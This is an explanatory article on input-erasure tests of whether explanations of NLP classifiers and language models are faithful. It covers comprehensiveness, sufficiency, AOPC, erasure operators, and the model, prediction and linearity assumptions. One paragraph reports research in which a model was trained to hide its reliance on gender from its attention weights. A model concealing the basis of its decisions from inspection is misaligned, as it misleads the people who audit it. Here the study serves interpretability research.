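# Input-erasure tests of explanation faithfulness and the model, prediction and linearity assumptions behind them

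## What is an input-erasure test?

An input-erasure test checks an explanation that names certain input words as the ones that mattered to a language model's output. A tester removes those words, runs the model again on the rest, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers read a large change as a sign that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The tests were first developed for text classifiers, which sort a text into one of a fixed set of classes, and they are still easiest to understand with a classifier as the example.

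### From text to probabilities

Consider a program that labels film reviews as positive, negative or neutral, and a review that reads "entirely predictable and lacks energy". The example comes from a textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* by Jurafsky and Martin (2026). The program first cuts the review into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. BERT, the language model that serves as the textbook's main example here, has a vocabulary of 30,000 of them. Each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers, and twelve layers of the network then mix information from the whole text into every vector. One of the final vectors, which belongs to a marker token at the very start, stands for the review as a whole. Call it h. Multiplying h by a table of learned weights W gives one raw score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

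z = hW, and p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Suppose the raw scores for negative, neutral and positive are 3, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the program predicts "negative" with a confidence of 0.84.

Anyone can inspect all of these numbers, but BERT has about 100 million parameters, and reading them does not explain why the model classified the review as negative. People therefore want explanations in terms of something they can read, which for text usually means the words of the input.

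### Attributions and rationales

Such explanations come in two forms. An attribution gives each input token a score for how much it mattered to the output. A rationale is a set of tokens named as the basis of the output, without scores. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) treats the two together, partly because people often make a rationale from an attribution by keeping the k tokens with the highest scores. An attribution for the film review might give "lacks" 0.6, "predictable" 0.5 and everything else close to zero. With k = 2, the rationale is "lacks" and "predictable".

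Researchers compute attributions in many ways. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when a token's vector changes slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation sends the output score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed, until every input has a share. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple, readable model to the results. Some researchers directly use the network's attention weights, which set how much each token's vector draws on the others.

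These methods can disagree about the same classifier, so someone has to decide which explanation to believe. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) compared two of them on a post from a newsgroup about space. For classes other than motorcycles, relevance propagation gave the word "ride" a strongly negative score, while the gradient method gave it a mildly positive one. The gradient method squares its values, so it cannot mark a word as evidence against a class.

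### Why a convincing explanation may be wrong

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against choosing the explanation that makes more sense. They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will offend again, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because, unlike an odd-looking one, it gives the judge no reason for suspicion. The judge then bases a decision with legal consequences on reasons that the model did not use.

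Pruthi and colleagues produced explanations of this kind on purpose. They trained a model to place very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using gender to make its predictions, as Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) describe in their survey *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*. Anyone who read the attention weights as an explanation would have found no sign of bias. Self-explanations, the accounts that language models write of their own outputs, raise the same worry. According to Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, people often find these persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong. In consumer credit, US law requires lenders to send rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and Shanklin and colleagues interpret the rules as requiring those reasons to reflect its actual basis.

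Two extreme cases from Lyu and colleagues show how much faithfulness and plausibility can differ. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. If we instead asked people which words they would rely on and presented their answer as the model's, the explanation would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. An implausible explanation is therefore ambiguous. If an attribution puts all the weight on "the" and "a", the method may have failed, or the classifier may be using those words because of some accident in its training data.

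People therefore cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to mark its explanations right or wrong would not need the explanations. Asking annotators to highlight the important words does not solve this problem, because the highlights show where people find evidence, which may differ from the evidence the model uses.

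Gold labels, the correct answers that people have assigned to the examples, are also unsuitable for judging faithfulness. If a classifier calls a hostile review positive, a faithful explanation has to describe how it reached that prediction as accurately as it would for a correct one. A measure that gives higher scores to explanations that point towards the correct answer starts to assess what the model should have done instead of what it did.

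Usefulness is also a poor measure of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would get better results because they would trust the correct answers, whose explanations look better, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the model's decisions.

### The reasoning of the test

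An erasure test does without human judges by putting the question to the model's behaviour. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The explanation amounts to a claim that certain tokens mattered to the output.
2. The tester erases those tokens and leaves the others in place.
3. If the claim is true, the output should change.

For the film review, the tester erases "predictable" and "lacks" and runs the classifier on "entirely and energy". If the probability of "negative" falls from 0.84 to, say, 0.40, that supports the explanation. If it falls only to 0.83, the two words apparently made little difference, which counts against the explanation.

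The reverse test erases the tokens that the explanation marks as unimportant, and the output should stay about the same. In the extreme case, the tester keeps only the rationale, so the classifier receives "predictable lacks" and should still predict "negative" with similar confidence.

A rationale can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose that either "predictable" or "lacks" would be enough for a negative prediction. A rationale consisting of "lacks" alone then passes the mirror test, because that word is enough for the prediction, but fails the first test, because erasing it leaves "predictable", which is also enough. A rationale that listed every word of the review would do well on both tests and explain nothing, so a fair comparison between explanations has to hold the number of tokens fixed.

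Erasing any set of words may disturb the output, so testers usually compare an explanation's score with a random baseline, the score from erasing or keeping the same number of randomly chosen tokens. An explanation that does no better than this baseline has not identified much.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) applied both kinds of check, agreement with people and erasure, to the same explanations in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which human annotators had marked the supporting evidence. Attention weights matched the human markings better than LIME's scores did on five of the seven datasets. On all seven, however, erasing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more than erasing the words with the highest attention weights, though the difference was under 0.02 on two of them. On a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, confidence fell by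 an average of 0.22 for LIME and 0.08 for attention. The two checks can therefore rank the same methods in opposite orders. The erasure results show that LIME is more faithful than attention only if erasure does measure faithfulness.

### Where the tests came from

Input-erasure tests began with images. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) wanted an objective way to compare heatmaps, which are attributions over the pixels of an image. They replaced small squares of the image with random values, starting with the square that the heatmap ranked highest, and tracked how quickly the classifier's score fell. They pointed out that a heatmap shows what influences the classifier, which need not match human intuition. Arras and colleagues (2016) applied the procedure to text by setting word vectors to zero in order of relevance.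 Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used erasure to produce explanations. They measured a word's importance by how much the model's output changed when the word was removed, and they also trained a system to look for the fewest words whose removal would flip a decision. *ERASER* later named the removal test comprehensiveness and the keep-only test sufficiency, and put both into the standard form that most later work uses.

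Both of the 2016 papers used gold labels in their measures. Arras and colleagues tracked the classifier's accuracy as they removed words, and Li and colleagues tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct label. DeYoung and colleagues later tracked the probability of the class that the model had predicted instead, whether or not it was correct.

The classifiers in this early work were tiny by present standards, but the measures are still used. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to test whether explanations stay faithful when engineers remove attention layers from large language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a version that counts how often the predicted class changes.

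Erasure is used both to make explanations and to grade them. Lyu and colleagues argue that grading this way implicitly takes one explanation method, the one based on removing words, as the truth by which all the others are judged.

### Why the inference is not automatic

The claim under test is about a process that the tester never observes. Shanklin and colleagues note that evaluations of this type reach the model only through a score computed from its output. If the probability of "negative" falls when the tester erases "lacks", the classifier may have been using "lacks" as evidence, or the pairing of "lacks" with "energy", or even the length of the review, and the probability could fall by the same amount in each case. Inferring the model's reasoning from its outputs therefore requires extra assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three in the literature, one about models, one about predictions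 and one about the independence of the parts of an input.

The other difficulty is that the outputs come from texts that nobody wrote. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) defines an input as out of distribution for a model when it does not come from the distribution of the model's training data, or of the data from the second round of training if the model has had one for a particular task. Hase, Xie and Bansal consider erased inputs generally out of distribution. For example, testers often replace a word with a mask token. The token appeared constantly in BERT's first round of training, which consisted of guessing hidden words, but as Jurafsky and Martin point out, it does not occur when people use the model for an ordinary task.

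Hase and colleagues illustrate a problem with erasure tests using a hypothetical version of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the word reduces every input to the same single mask token. The classifier was never trained on that input, so its output depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training. Yet every erasure score for this classifier is a comparison with that output.

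Hooker and colleagues, who worked on images, had already pointed out in 2019 that a model may do worse on altered inputs either because information is missing or because the inputs are unlike those it was trained on. The drop in performance alone doesn't show which is the cause. Lyu and colleagues think the problem is more serious for text, since removing one pixel hardly changes a picture, while removing one word can leave a sentence ungrammatical or meaningless. For example, a person who disliked a film would not write "entirely and energy". If the classifier is less sure that this string is negative, the erased words may have contained the evidence, or the classifier may not have been trained on anything like it.

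## How are erasure scores calculated?

Most erasure tests report two scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure how much the model's confidence changes when words are removed. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) describe the pair as the typical way to quantify faithfulness. In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used both scores to compare a new attribution method with six older ones on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a generative language model. The new method did much better than the others on comprehensiveness and about as well on sufficiency.

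### The procedure

For a classifier, the calculation usually goes like this:

1. Run the model on the full text. Note the class it predicts and the probability of that class. The test follows this class throughout, even if the model later prefers another.
2. Rank the tokens from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
3. Choose how many tokens to erase.
4. Erase them with an operator, such as deletion or a mask token.
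5. Run the same model, without retraining it, on the altered text.
6. Subtract the new probability of the original class from the old one.
7. Repeat for other numbers of tokens, and average the differences over these sizes and over all the texts in the dataset.

Several of these steps can be done in more than one way. When DeYoung and colleagues use a single cut-off, they erase as many tokens as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. The tokens may come from anywhere in the text or form one unbroken phrase. Where the input combines a question with a document, Hase and colleagues erase only from the document, because the question specifies what information the model should find.

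The difference in step 6 can also cover all the classes. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) used erasure to choose the best rationale for each text. It tested several measures of the distance between the two sets of class probabilities, and these worked about as well as the fall in the predicted class's probability alone.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

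Let f(x) be the probability of the predicted class on the full text x, and let R be the rationale. The definitions of DeYoung and colleagues are:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R only)

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency count as more faithful.

Suppose a two-class model gives the invented review "A funny film with a superb cast and a decent script" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and an attribution ranks "superb" first and "funny" second. Removing those two words leaves "A film with a cast and a decent script", and the probability falls to 0.40. Keeping only those two words gives a probability of 0.88. The explanation therefore does well on both comprehensiveness, which is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and sufficiency, which is 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07.

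Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model is more confident without the words that supposedly drove its prediction, which counts against the explanation. Negative sufficiency means the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text, which can happen when the rest of the text contains evidence for another class. On a dataset of medical trial reports, DeYoung and colleagues found an average sufficiency of −0.138 for rationales chosen by a gradient method.

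### Necessary words and adequate words

Comprehensiveness measures whether the rationale is necessary for the prediction, and sufficiency measures whether the rationale is enough without the rest of the text. A word can be sufficient but not necessary, like "lacks" in the earlier film review. Words that work only in combination with others can be necessary even though they aren't sufficient by themselves.

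In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) scored rationales that people had marked. One Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, but the annotators had marked only one. Keeping only the marked words did not lower the model's confidence that the comment was an attack. Erasing them lowered it by only 0.001, because the other attack was still there.

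The opposite happened with a pair of sentences, one saying that a man "sits" on a couch and the other that he is "laying" down on it. The model's task was to classify whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Erasing the two marked verbs lowered its confidence by 0.999, but keeping only those verbs lowered it by 0.998. The model had not learned to detect the contradiction from the verbs alone, as a person can.

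The two scores can also rank attribution methods in opposite orders. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that a gradient method beat attention weights on comprehensiveness (0.142 to 0.129) but lost on sufficiency (0.112 to 0.097), where lower scores are better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible for two explanations of a single prediction. They trace the conflict to the explanation, since a list of words does not specify whether those words are necessary for the prediction or sufficient for it. A tester has to decide which of these claims matters before choosing a score.

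### Averaging over rationale sizes

A single cut-off ignores the order of the words within the rationale. To take account of it, testers erase the tokens step by step, starting with the highest-ranked, and average the falls. Samek and colleagues named the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For a text of N tokens, one common version is:

AOPC = (1/N) Σ_i [f(x) − f(x without the top i tokens)], for i = 1 to N

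Here is the invented review again, with three erasures. The random order happens to remove "with", then "cast", then "funny".

| Words erased | Probability, ranked order | Fall | Probability, random order | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Average | | 0.47 | | 0.14 |

The attribution's order scores much better than the random one. The average also depends on how the important words are ordered. If another attribution had the same top three words but put "decent" first and "superb" last, the falls might be 0.05, 0.31 and 0.60, with an average of only 0.32.

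A single random order may score unusually high or low by chance, so DeYoung and colleagues average the random baseline over ten runs. On a fact-checking dataset, attention weights score 0.037 on comprehensiveness, barely above the baseline's 0.034.

Studies also average over different erasure steps. Samek and colleagues replaced the first 100 squares of each image, about 16% of its area, because they were interested only in the most relevant regions. DeYoung and colleagues erase the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, which makes texts of different lengths comparable. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, continue until no original tokens remain, and propose rescaling the result to the range each model can reach on each text.

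The divisor also varies between studies. Samek and colleagues and DeYoung and colleagues count the starting point, where nothing is missing and the fall is zero, as an extra step. The falls in the table would then average 1.40 / 4 = 0.35 instead of 0.47. This does not affect how explanations rank within a study, but it makes raw scores hard to compare across studies.

Plotting the probability after each erasure gives a deletion curve, and AOPC corresponds to the area between that curve and the original confidence. A good explanation makes the curve drop early. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with everything erased and restores the tokens from the highest-ranked down. Suppose the invented model gives "positive" a probability of 0.35 on an empty text, 0.74 with "superb" restored and 0.88 with "funny" restored as well. The curve rises early, so the area under it is large, which counts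 in the explanation's favour. Every point on an insertion curve is a keep-only test, so Shanklin and colleagues group the area under it with sufficiency, and AOPC with comprehensiveness.

Testing many sizes takes time because each one requires another run of the model. Chrysostomou and Aletras erased tokens in steps of 2% of the text instead of one at a time when searching for the best rationale length. On long documents, this made the search seven times faster, with little effect on the quality of the rationales.

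### Decision flips

Some measures record only whether the predicted class changes, regardless of how far the probability falls. One tests whether erasing the top-ranked token changes the class. Another measures the fraction of tokens that the tester must erase, in ranked order, before the class changes. In the invented example, the probability of "positive" is 0.70 after one erasure, so the prediction stays the same, but it falls to 0.40 after two, and the prediction becomes "negative". The explanation therefore fails the one-token test and scores 2/11, or 18%, on the fraction measure, where lower is better.

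Flips are easy to interpret, but they discard information. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) reports that erasing the top token flips the decision at most 14% of the time, even for recent attribution methods. The one-token test therefore cannot distinguish a good explanation from a bad one for most texts. The fraction measure can, but the number of model runs it needs depends on how soon the flip comes, whereas comprehensiveness and sufficiency needed at most five runs in that study.

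Testers can also compare decision flips with a random baseline. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reports such a test on attention weights inside the model. The researchers zeroed the highest weight and, separately, a random weight, then looked at cases where only one of the two changes flipped the decision. If attention marks importance, zeroing the highest weight should cause nearly all of these flips. On some datasets, zeroing the random weight caused a noticeable share of them.

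Chrysostomou and Aletras measure prediction flips across a whole dataset. They treat the model's original predictions as the correct answers and calculate how well its predictions after erasure match them, so they don't need the gold labels that the earlier tests used.

### Different versions of sufficiency

Readers have to check the definition of sufficiency before comparing results, because a low value is good in some papers and bad in others. Carton and colleagues reverse the score and do not let the fall go below zero:

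sufficiency = 1 − max(0, f(x) − f(R only))

The invented explanation then scores 0.93 instead of 0.07, and a higher score is better. Chrysostomou and Aletras use the same form. The limit at zero keeps the score between 0 and 1, but it hides cases where the rationale alone makes the model more confident, because they all score 1.

Carton and colleagues also correct for the model's behaviour on an empty text. In one of their examples, annotators marked nothing in the comment "makes sense . have a good one ." because it contained no attack. The model predicts "no attack" even when it receives no words, so this empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency. The correction divides the scores by the fall in the model's output from the full text to an empty one. For the invented review, that fall is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, so comprehensiveness becomes 0.55 / 0.60 = 0.92 and reversed sufficiency becomes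 1 − 0.07 / 0.60 = 0.88. An empty rationale then gets zero on both.

Hong and colleagues instead divide the change by the original probability and ignore its sign. Comprehensiveness for the invented review would be 0.55 / 0.95 = 0.58, and sufficiency would stay at about 0.07. They call sufficiency "retained probability" but treat lower values as better, which makes sense only because their formula measures the probability lost. Because they ignore the sign, a rise in confidence counts the same as a fall of equal size.

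The set of erasures can differ too. Hase and colleagues keep the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and average the four results. Edin and colleagues erase the lowest-ranked tokens first and average the results from every step until no tokens remain. For the eleven-word review, their average would include every text from the one missing only its lowest-ranked word to the one with all its words erased, so it measures the quality of the whole ranking more than the adequacy of a short rationale.

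### Ways to erase a token

A language model needs some input, so the tester has to decide what it receives in place of the erased words. Six operators are common:

- **Deletion** removes the token and closes the gap. The text becomes shorter, and every later token moves to an earlier position, which matters because models such as BERT use position numbers to keep track of word order.
- **A mask token** puts a special marker in the word's place.
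- **A zero vector** leaves the slot in place but replaces the numbers that represent the word with zeros.
- **A closed attention mask** leaves the token in the sequence but prevents the model from drawing on it. The tester sets the attention to that token to zero and rescales the remaining weights so that they still add up to one.
- **A substitute word** replaces the token with another word, such as "large" for "superb".
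- **Averaging over substitutes** tries several replacements and weights each result by how likely that word is in the context.

| Operator | Length | Positions of other words | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Shorter | Shift | Often broken |
| Mask token | Same | Same | A marker fills the gap |
| Zero vector | Same | Same | The slot is blank |
| Closed attention mask | Same, but the model ignores the slot | Same | The word is missing |
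| Substitute word | Usually the same | Usually the same | Usually intact |
| Averaging over substitutes | Usually the same | Usually the same | Usually intact in each version |

The zero vector is convenient because a tester can produce it by multiplication, without adding a new marker to the model's vocabulary. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) describes multiplying every number in a token's vector by a mask value, where 1 keeps the token and 0 erases it. A value of 0.25 would shrink the vector to a quarter of its size. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses similar partial erasure in softer versions of both scores.

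Substitute words produce the most natural text, but they bring in evidence of their own. If the tester replaces "superb" with "terrible", the probability of "positive" will probably fall much further than if the replacement is "large". The score then reflects the contrast between two words. Averaging reduces this dependence on a single choice:

average probability = Σ_v p(v | the other words) × f(x with v in the gap)

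Suppose a language model gives three candidates for the gap in "a ... cast": "large" with probability 0.5, "strong" with 0.3 and "weak" with 0.2. If the classifier's probabilities of "positive" for the three versions are 0.70, 0.90 and 0.30, the weighted average is 0.35 + 0.27 + 0.06 = 0.68. The fall from 0.95 is 0.27. Hase and colleagues used BERT to generate ten samples for each text, which took over ten times as long as the other operators they tried.

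Many generative models have no mask token, because a model that learns only to continue a text doesn't need one. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts models like BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words, with generative models like GPT-4 and Llama 2, which predict each token from the ones before it. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text marker instead. That marker already has a meaning for the model, so it is an awkward substitute for a missing word.

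Averaging does not require a marker. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) average over substitutes for one prompt token at a time, drawn from the whole vocabulary, while keeping the prompt's length fixed. The weights in this average depend on how likely each substitute is given the words that follow it. A generative model does not report this directly, so they derive the weights from its next-token probabilities with Bayes' rule. To calculate the score, they divide the probability of the response under the real prompt by its average probability under the substitutes, then take the logarithm.

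The choice of operator can change the results considerably. Hase and colleagues erased the same random tokens with five operators, so any difference in the classifiers' accuracy had to come from the operator. The mask token and the closed attention mask reduced accuracy the least overall, and Hase and colleagues recommend using one of them for models with ordinary training. On short film reviews, the zero vector lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than the mask token did. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) instead averages its results over deletion, the mask token and the closed attention mask, so that no single operator determines the outcome.

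## What do the model, prediction and linearity assumptions say?

Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition of faithfulness, only tests that different teams had designed for their own papers. They traced those tests back to three assumptions that connect a model's outputs to its reasoning. The table lists each assumption with the corollaries they drew from it.

| Assumption | Statement | Corollaries |
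|---|---|---|
| Model | Two models give the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. | 1.1: A method is unfaithful if it explains models that make the same decisions differently. 1.2: An explanation is unfaithful if it leads to other decisions than the model it explains. |
| Prediction | On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. | 2: A method is unfaithful if its explanations differ when both the inputs and the outputs are similar. |
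| Linearity | Some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and the parts contribute independently of each other. | 3: Under certain circumstances, attributions can be faithful. |

Jacovi and Goldberg present these assumptions as the working definitions that the research community was already using, rather than as truths, and leave the debate about their merit to later work. In a footnote to the linearity assumption, they say that the criticism of it is justified and that they do not necessarily endorse it.

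### The two halves of "if and only if"

The model assumption combines two claims. The much safer one is that models with the same reasoning process give the same predictions. This is nearly true by definition, because the same steps applied to the same input lead to the same output. It can fail when chance is involved, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a large language model can give different outputs for an identical input.

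The claim that models with the same predictions must share a reasoning process is doubtful. Lyu and colleagues reject it using the example of sorting algorithms, which produce the same sorted list by different steps.

Corollary 1.1 depends on the doubtful claim that equal predictions guarantee equal reasoning. If they did, a faithful method would have to explain two models with equal predictions identically. Without that guarantee, the explanations may differ because the models do. Corollary 1.2 treats the explanation as a small model and needs only the safe claim that if its decisions differ from the original model's, the two cannot be reasoning in the same way. Lyu and colleagues recommend tests based on Corollary 1.2 but do not accept Corollary 1.1 as a requirement for faithfulness.

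The prediction assumption also splits into two claims. The first is that similar reasoning leads to similar decisions on similar inputs. If so, a very different decision shows that the reasoning changed. The second claim, which is riskier and which Corollary 2 depends on, is that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning. Lyu and colleagues imagine two photographs of cats that differ only in fur length. A model could label both "cat" with about the same confidence but rely on body shape for one and ear shape for the other.

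### The two claims in the linearity assumption

The linearity assumption contains no "if and only if", but it also makes two claims, one about unequal importance and one about independence. A strict way to write independence is as a sum:

score = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N

Here b is a constant and each c depends on only one token. If "superb" adds 2 to the raw score for "positive" and "funny" adds 1, erasing "superb" lowers the score by 2 whether or not "funny" is present. "Superb" is also more important to the score than "funny".

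The linearity assumption makes two claims, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently, and either can hold without the other. A model that only counts the words in a review treats them as independent and equally important. A model that reverses the sentiment of any word after "not" gives some words more importance than others, but the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it. An attribution can still rank the words for this model, but a single number for "good" cannot describe both of its effects.

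Corollary 3 is weaker than the other corollaries. It allows that attributions can be faithful in some circumstances, but Jacovi and Goldberg do not specify which.

### Explanations that make predictions

Some explanations are themselves models. For example, someone can explain a classifier by training a small decision tree to imitate it. In such cases, testers apply Corollary 1.2 by measuring fidelity, which *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines as how accurately the explanation imitates the original model. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), which applies the idea to BERT-based language models, gives this formula:

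fidelity = number of examples on which the explanation and the model agree / number of examples

If the tree and the classifier agree on 930 of 1,000 reviews, fidelity is 0.93. The calculation doesn't use gold labels, so a tree that copies the classifier's mistakes scores higher than one that corrects them.

High fidelity does not prove that an explanation is faithful. That inference assumes that models with matching outputs also reason the same way, which is the doubtful half of the model assumption. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds predictors from explanations and compares their performance with the original model's. The gap was small on its datasets, but the paper acknowledges that a predictor built from an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons.

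An attribution does not make predictions by itself, so the tester needs a way to derive a prediction from it. Lyu and colleagues describe a simple rule that adds up the scores of certain tokens and compares the total with a threshold. Another option is to show people the input and the explanation and ask them to guess the model's output. People may guess wrong because the explanation is unfaithful or because they didn't understand it, and they may guess right only because the explanation gave the answer away. At the extreme, an explanation that consists only of the predicted label would score perfectly.

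### Stability under small changes

Testers apply Corollary 2 by changing the input slightly, in a way that leaves the output about the same, and checking whether the explanation changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this with a ratio:

L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ close to x

Here e(x) is the attribution for x, written as a list of numbers, and the double bars denote distance. Suppose two inputs are 0.1 apart and their attributions are (0.6, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.7). The attributions are about 0.71 apart, so the ratio is 7.1. A higher ratio means a less stable method. The ratio has no single ideal value, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it only to compare methods.

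They tested LIME and SHAP, a related method that uses a rule from game theory to divide the output among the features. Both gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network, the explanations of neighbouring points sometimes differed considerably. In another experiment, they made a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog. The classifier's probability for "bull mastiff" went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient-based heatmap looked very different.

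This test is harder to run on text. Jacovi and Goldberg note that text inputs are discrete, so a tester cannot change a word by an arbitrarily small amount. The tester could replace it with a synonym instead, but Lyu and colleagues warn that words that people consider similar in meaning may not have similar representations inside the model.

An unstable explanation can also be correct. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree whose first split depends on one feature. Two inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches, where the tree may use completely different features. A faithful explanation then has to change abruptly between the two inputs.

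Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed that this can happen with text. To observe a change in reasoning without trusting any attribution method, they trained a model with an extractor that chose about 20% of the words in a sentence and a classifier that saw only those words. They then replaced up to 10% of each sentence's words with synonyms, looking for replacements that kept the predicted label but changed the extractor's choice as much as possible. For 31.8% of the sentences in a sentiment dataset, they found a version where none of the chosen words overlapped with the original choice, even when synonyms counted as the same word. When they could replace up to 20% of the words, this rose to 50.5%.

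A stability test would penalise an accurate explanation of these pairs. The percentages come from a deliberate search for bad cases, so they do not measure how often reasoning changes in ordinary use, but they show that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. Ju and colleagues point out that, with two classes, even completely random reasoning would give the same label half the time. They suggest testing explanation methods on models that resist such attacks and leaving out low-confidence predictions.

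Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already asked whether explanations should be stable when the model is not, and they think it depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including unstable ones, while someone trying to understand the subject the model was trained on needs the stable ones.

### A shift that cancels out

Jacovi and Goldberg also place a test from *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) under the prediction assumption, although the test compares two networks. Both classify handwritten digits. One receives pixel values between 0 and 1, and the other receives the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. Kindermans and colleagues adjusted the constants in the second network's first layer to cancel the shift exactly.

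For example, a unit with a weight of 2 and a constant of 0 turns a pixel value of 0.5 into 2 × 0.5 = 1. In the other network, the pixel value is −0.5 and the constant is 2, so the output is again 2 × (−0.5) + 2 = 1. Everything after this unit is identical in the two networks.

The gradient is 2 in both networks, and methods that use only gradients passed. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 1 in one network and −1 in the other, so that method failed. Layer-wise relevance propagation also failed. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one, failed with a reference of all zeros but passed with a black image.

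The sorting-algorithm objection is weak here, because the networks share their weights and carry out the same calculation once the shift cancels. The failures are still fairly understandable. Zero represents a black pixel in one network and a white pixel in the other, so a method that measures importance relative to zero compares the digit with two different images. Researchers who erase a word by setting its vector to zero should likewise check what zero represents in the model.

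### Consistency tests for language models

*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) bases one test on the model assumption and another on the prediction assumption. The tests used a Transformer, the architecture behind BERT and GPT, and two older architectures, an LSTM and a QRNN. Each network took the beginning of a sentence as input and predicted a grammatical property of the next word, such as whether a verb would be singular or a pronoun feminine.

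The input-consistency test swaps nouns in a way that should not affect the reasoning. For example, "The nun bought the son a gift because" becomes "The woman bought the boy a gift because", and the next word could be "she" in both. The model-consistency test compares the original network with a smaller one trained to imitate it. The Transformer went from 16 layers to 4, and the other two networks lost one layer each. Both tests measure the correlation between the two sets of word scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

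The table shows results for two attribution methods on two artificial datasets, one about verbs and one about pronouns, for cases where the network predicted the expected form. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

| Network | Method | Input consistency, verbs | Input consistency, pronouns | Model consistency, verbs | Model consistency, pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
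| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| QRNN | Integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

SmoothGrad was the more consistent method on the Transformer but did badly on the QRNN, so a result for one network does not carry over to another. Model consistency was lower than input consistency. The drop was larger for the LSTM and QRNN than for the Transformer, even though their smaller versions had lost less than 20% of their parameters and the Transformer's had lost 61%.

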